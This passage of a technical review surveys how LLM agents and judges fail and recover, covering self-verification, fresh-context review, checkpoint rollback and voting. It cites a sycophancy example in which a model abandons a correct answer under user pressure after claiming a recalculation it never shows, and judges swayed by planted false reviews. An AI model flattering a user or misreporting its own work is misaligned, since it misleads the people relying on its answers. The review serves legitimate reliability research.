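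The cause of a failure may also lie outside the agents. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. A judge's harness could likewise return a default verdict after a crash, and a developer who studied only the judge's reasoning would not find the cause.

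### The few records of judges

Records of judges are much scarcer, and most of the published ones are single cases. *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, contains another example of upstream lock-in, in a three-step judge whose first step turns a screenshot into text for the other two. In this case, the first step left out the visual details of a photograph, so the later steps could not check claims that the screenshot supported.

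Brown and colleagues published the trace of the judge that rejected a successful database migration after reading a false expert review. After six checks, the judge wrote that the evidence was clear. It then ran three more checks to reconcile its findings with the review, and still answered "no" with a confidence of 0.7. This case resembles the 19 runs in which agents acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on, except that here the evidence came from the judge's own repeated checks.

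Zhao, Li and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a simple judge of unfinished coding runs. It read the first part of a trace, without being told how the run ended, and decided whether the agent could no longer recover. It caught 18.2% of the runs that were past recovery when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For failures caused by a neglected requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. Like the checker that received a corrupted handoff, the judge could not recognise a departure from a requirement it had never seen. It seldom flagged a run before recovery had become impossible.

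The mix of errors may also differ between judges and other agents. Misread observations started 11% of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied and 4.4% of those in the coding traces. Judges spend most of their steps reading, so misreading may well account for a larger share of their errors. If it does, a developer who prioritized a judge's errors using counts from task-doing agents would give misreading too little attention.

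## Trials of rechecking, rollback and voting

Recovery steps help most when they add something the original step lacked, such as a test result, a second model or a note on what went wrong last time. Asking a model to recheck the same material helps little and can turn correct findings into wrong ones. Most of the trials below studied agents that do tasks or models that read a fixed set of material. No published trial appears to measure how often an agent-style judge corrects its own false findings.

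### The same model in the same context

In the simplest recheck, a model reviews its own answer. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and that trying sometimes made their answers worse, according to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026). The earlier experiment with hidden trace steps had a similar result for judges that reviewed a verdict without new evidence.

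The wording of the request also affects the answer. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether a number in a short program would be smaller or larger than 93.5 after 54 rounds. It correctly answered "smaller" and kept that answer when the user neutrally asked for a final one. When the user added "I'm fairly confident this was wrong", the model announced a recalculation but showed none, and switched to the wrong answer. In a companion example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from a wrong answer to the right one. A request that hints at an error may therefore make a judge correct more wrong findings but also abandon more right ones.

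### Agents that test their own work

Self-checking is more useful when the agent can run something. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that do tasks through the command line. These agents checked their work in the same context where they produced it, but could compile code, run tests and inspect files.

To tell whether a check was right, the researchers needed to know whether the work was correct when the check began. Three language models read each recorded run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests. They did this for three runs of each model on 89 tasks.

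Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs, although their basic instructions did not tell them to. The table shows what followed.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions exposed by the check | Exposed errors repaired | Passed solutions that were right | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 32% | 61% | 49% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 64% | 79% |
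| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 67% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 63% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 30% | 27% |

When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but solutions that passed were correct only about half the time. The checks missed almost 40% of the wrong solutions and flagged just under 10% of the correct ones as wrong.

The checks passed nearly as many wrong solutions as right ones, partly because two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong. If 90% of the first solutions had been right, about 95% of those that passed the same checks would have been correct. A judge whose first answers are usually right could therefore trust a pass more.

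Stronger models exposed a smaller share of their errors, perhaps because those errors were subtler, but they repaired far more of the ones they exposed. Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98, partly because every repair directly raises final accuracy.

These rates cover only the first round of checks, before any repair, so they overstate how many errors survived to the end. GLM-5.2 gained 34 points between its first and final solutions, and repairs of errors exposed in the first round account for about 22 of them. Most of the rest probably came from the agent later fixing errors that the first round missed.

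Luo and colleagues then trained weaker models to check and repair solutions better. In their method, a small model works until it has a complete solution. GLM-5.2 then takes over in the same context and environment, checks the solution, repairs any fault and checks again. The small model is trained only on GLM-5.2's part of the run, and only if the final solution passes the official tests. Imitation-learning theory suggests much the same remedy, which is to train a model on how an expert acts in situations created by the model's own mistakes.

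The table compares this method with training on complete runs by GLM-5.2 on the same tasks. The figures are changes in success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Command line: new method | Command line: complete runs | Software repair: new method | Software repair: complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +9.7 | +1.1 | −2.2 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +16.9 | +8.6 | +2.2 | −6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +11.6 | +7.1 | +4.3 | −12.3 |

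On the command-line tasks, better first solutions contributed 5.5 points of the average gain, and better checking and repair contributed 7.2. Fewer than 2% of runs went from a right solution to a wrong one. On tasks that both the original and trained models could solve, the trained models wrote about three to four times as much text but took 12% to 36% fewer turns and used up to 22% fewer tokens in total.

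Developers could train judges the same way, but a judge has less to test its findings against. The judge in the running example would have to choose a check that could prove its finding wrong, such as running the training script to see which loader the script uses.

### A fresh context

Reviewing work in the context that produced it can make a model lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and rate their correctness. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the project's tests from those that failed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

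| Where the model rated its own patch | Score |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In a follow-up to the message containing the patch | 0.92 |
| In the same message as the patch | 0.89 |

The ratings rose mainly for wrong patches. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from seeing the code in its own earlier message. The bias disappeared when another model had written that code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

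A judge's note about the loader is also its own output, so the judge may be too lenient when it rechecks the note in the same session. If so, experiments that plant a false note in a judge's context may underestimate the problem, because the judge did not write that note.

Evidence that a fresh context helps a reviewer find more errors is weaker. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each and had the same model review them.

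| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |

A review in a new session did better than a second review in the original session, but not reliably better than a single review there. The first version of Song's paper also reported a clear advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run might not be genuine model output. The remaining same-model records cannot be fully verified either.

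Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the difference may have been so small partly because Song planted the errors after the model had written the work, so the model wasn't reviewing its own mistakes. A new session might help more with errors that a judge makes itself. The extra session can be short because the reviewer receives only the work.

Adding a different model may catch more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the same 150 errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

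A recheck can lose the benefit of a fresh context if it includes the old verdict. Brown and colleagues found that even a note from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. The simple countermeasures they tried prevented some harmful changes but also some helpful ones. Sauron's verifier avoids part of the problem because it is not given the investigator's reasoning.

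The question a recheck asks also matters. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that gave one-sided verdicts on claims whose evidence pointed both ways. In one condition, the judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim. They usually listed the counter-evidence but still gave a one-sided verdict, although two open-weight judges did so less often (27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37). When asked in a new context whether the evidence was mixed, the judges correctly said yes about as often. A recheck that asks whether the evidence is mixed may therefore catch errors that a request to confirm the verdict would miss.

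### Going back to the source

A recheck needs the underlying evidence if it is to overturn a finding for a good reason. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure that rereads the evidence without seeing the first verdict. For each of 300 real-world claims, they prepared a packet containing the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, mixed with unrelated passages. Their procedure, called the Tribunal, has four steps:

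1. One model call selects quotations that support or refute the claim, and another independently looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
2. Software checks that each quotation appears in its source.
3. An auditor, which is another model call, decides what each quotation shows without knowing what the proposer said it showed.
4. Software keeps the quotations on which the auditor and the proposer agree, then either derives a verdict from them or abstains.

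A single judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims. When the researchers replaced its verdict with the Tribunal's wherever the Tribunal reached one, the count rose to 195. The Tribunal alone was right on 153 to 164, because it abstained on almost half the claims. Using a larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable.

The Tribunal overturned 4% to 5% of each judge's correct verdicts. For the 9-billion-parameter judge, that is about 8 verdicts, so the Tribunal must have corrected about 17 of the 114 wrong ones. By the recheck formula, a Tribunal with those rates helps only when the judge is wrong on more than about 23% of claims. This judge was wrong on 38%, so the Tribunal helped. At the same rates, it would make a judge as accurate as Sauron worse, since Sauron was wrong on only about 2.5% of its verdicts.

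Rechecking stored verdicts can also introduce new errors. In one experiment from *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, the researchers flipped a quarter of the recorded outcomes in a store of past cases, which biased a model's decisions on new cases. They then had a verifier decide the past cases again from their facts. This seemed to remove most of the bias from the flipped outcomes, but the verifier's own mistakes added new bias. By the study's main measure, the four versions of the verifier reduced the bias by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out no reduction.

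A judge that overturns an early finding also has to reconsider the later findings that relied on it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a design for AI systems that analyse programs, proposes working in rounds. After each round, the software selects assessments to lower or withdraw, records the old values and the reasons, resets the affected assessments and starts another round. In the running example, correcting the finding about the loader would also reopen those about the training and the results. A limit on the number of rounds would keep the judge from revising its findings forever. The design is a proposal, so its repair rate is unknown.

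### Returning to an earlier state

Backtracking does more than add a correction to the end of the context. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a backtracking system for agents that do engineering work on a computer. It works as follows:

1. Whenever the model makes a decision, the software saves a checkpoint that pairs the agent's context with the contents of its working folder.
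2. If the agent decides that it is stuck, it asks for a list of up to 80 checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the agent did next and which files changed.
3. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt, covering such things as which ideas proved wrong and what to try instead.
4. The software restores the context and the files to that checkpoint. It takes the earlier model replies and tool results from its log instead of generating them again.
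5. The software adds the new note, and any notes from previous returns, to the restored context. The agent then continues from there.

The system can't undo effects outside the working folder, such as a request already sent to an online service.

To test it, Zhuang and colleagues created MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements hidden from the agent. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one the work fails. A run ends when the work meets every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail the same one.

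The researchers compared AgentRewind with letting the agent continue from where it was, restarting it with notes on its earlier failures, and letting it continue while another model blocked actions that looked unsafe.

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue with a safety reviewer | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
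| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The advantage over starting again was not statistically significant for GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind completed 69 runs in which continuing failed, and it failed in 6 that continuing completed. It also helped more on tasks that took many steps. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting again.

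In one MettleBench task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, leaving six damaged ones unchanged. Because of a wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the damaged files. The agent that continued after this error could not recreate them exactly. The agent that started again recovered the files but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 new attempts met every requirement. AgentRewind returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and chose the right setting.

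A separate test started from 50 runs in which agents had continued and failed. Starting from identical copies of those failed states, agents that continued again completed 4 tasks, while agents that could rewind completed 15.

### Why restoring a state may not be enough

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of AgentRewind, using GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
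| Does not restore the context | 65.9% |
| Never rewinds (Continue) | 62.2% |
| Carries no note back | 51.2% |
| Does not restore the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. If the software restores the context but not the files, the agent's record no longer matches its working folder. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar problem when they corrected an agent's history but left the wrong value in the grid. If the agent carries no note back, it returns to the point before its mistake with no warning against repeating it.

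Suppose the judge in the running example returns to the end of step 1. Its context still contains the note "Loader is an empty shell", so it will probably search for placeholder data again. The new plans described earlier had the same weakness, because they were still based on the old false belief. The judge has to return to a point before it wrote the note. Even then, it may search for "loader" and open the backup copy again unless it carries back a warning that the first hit was an old draft.

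Rollback cannot remove false information that was in the judge's context from the start. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, for example, every checkpoint would include the false expert reviews. A judge can also choose the wrong return point, since even people who study a long trace often disagree about where an error began. The note may also be wrong, because the judge writes it while still holding the beliefs that caused the error.

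Unlike these engineering agents, a judge seldom changes files, so restoring them should matter less than it did on MettleBench, although any findings the judge has saved outside its context would also need restoring. A more serious difference is that a judge gets no feedback like MettleBench's after wrongly recording "not met", so it may never decide to go back.

Rolling back also discards good work. If a judge returns to its first step after checking 20 unrelated requirements, it loses 19 findings that may all be correct. Resetting only the findings that depend on the mistake would avoid this, if the judge has recorded which ones do. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens, so their success rates don't show how much extra work the gains required.

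### Several independent attempts

Voting can correct an error without anyone noticing it, as long as most attempts get the step right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

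The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The calls did not include the rest of the puzzle's history, so earlier errors could not accumulate in the context. The software kept requesting answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call. It also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The system completed every move without an error.

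If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer first gets ahead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The chance that every step is right is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1% per vote, a million-move solution has almost no chance of being flawless if each move gets one vote. The chance rises to 35% if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and to 99.9% if it must lead by three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even long tasks need few extra votes per step.

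The steps must be small, however. If each call made many moves, fewer correct attempts would agree, because they would have to match on every move. For a given reliability, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Even with small steps, the researchers needed at least three replies for each of the million moves.

The next table applies the formula to a judge that makes 20 findings, where each vote is right 95% of the time. In the last column, one finding is like the loader example, and a misleading search result makes each vote on it right only 40% of the time.

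| Required lead | Average votes per ordinary finding | All 20 right | All 20 right, with one misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 95% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 99.7% | 23% |

Voting helps a great deal when errors are unrelated, but when a shared cause makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, adding votes eventually makes the result worse.

Meyerson and colleagues found shared errors even in their simple puzzle. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong more often than that, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or malformed replies reduced these double errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and malformed replies also tended to contain bad reasoning. Length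 may be a less reliable warning sign for a judge, because a hard finding can need a long explanation.

Shared errors are a bigger problem in fact-checking. Pavlíček and colleagues asked their 9-billion-parameter judge for five verdicts on each claim, with the passages in a different order each time. The majority was right on 196 of the 300 claims, compared with 186 for a single verdict. If each verdict had been right 62% of the time and the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 215. Voting gained about as much as the Tribunal did at a similar cost. It also did better than a larger judge from the same model family, which was right on only 156 claims because it abstained far more often.

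Using different models doesn't guarantee independent votes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at 84 cases in which Jev, a cheaper kind of judging model, was confidently wrong. Language-model judges repeated its wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), about twice the rate expected if the errors were unrelated.

### Which verification tasks can be cut up

Voting on small steps suits checks that need little context and have short answers that software can compare. Examples include whether a required file exists, whether a total in a report matches the source, and whether a given database row has migrated. For such checks, a judge could cast each vote with the relevant source in view but without its own earlier findings.

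Other parts of a judge's work are harder to divide. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and included the complete position of the puzzle in every call, but the files a judge will need and the number of steps it will take are often unknown in advance. A judge may also have to interpret ambiguous requirements, which caused most of Sauron's disagreements with human graders. If a judge always reads such requirements strictly, taking five votes won't change the result.

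Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting models also vote on how to divide a task, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. A judge could likewise take votes on which file contains the current loader, but the votes would help only if the voters looked for the loader in different ways.
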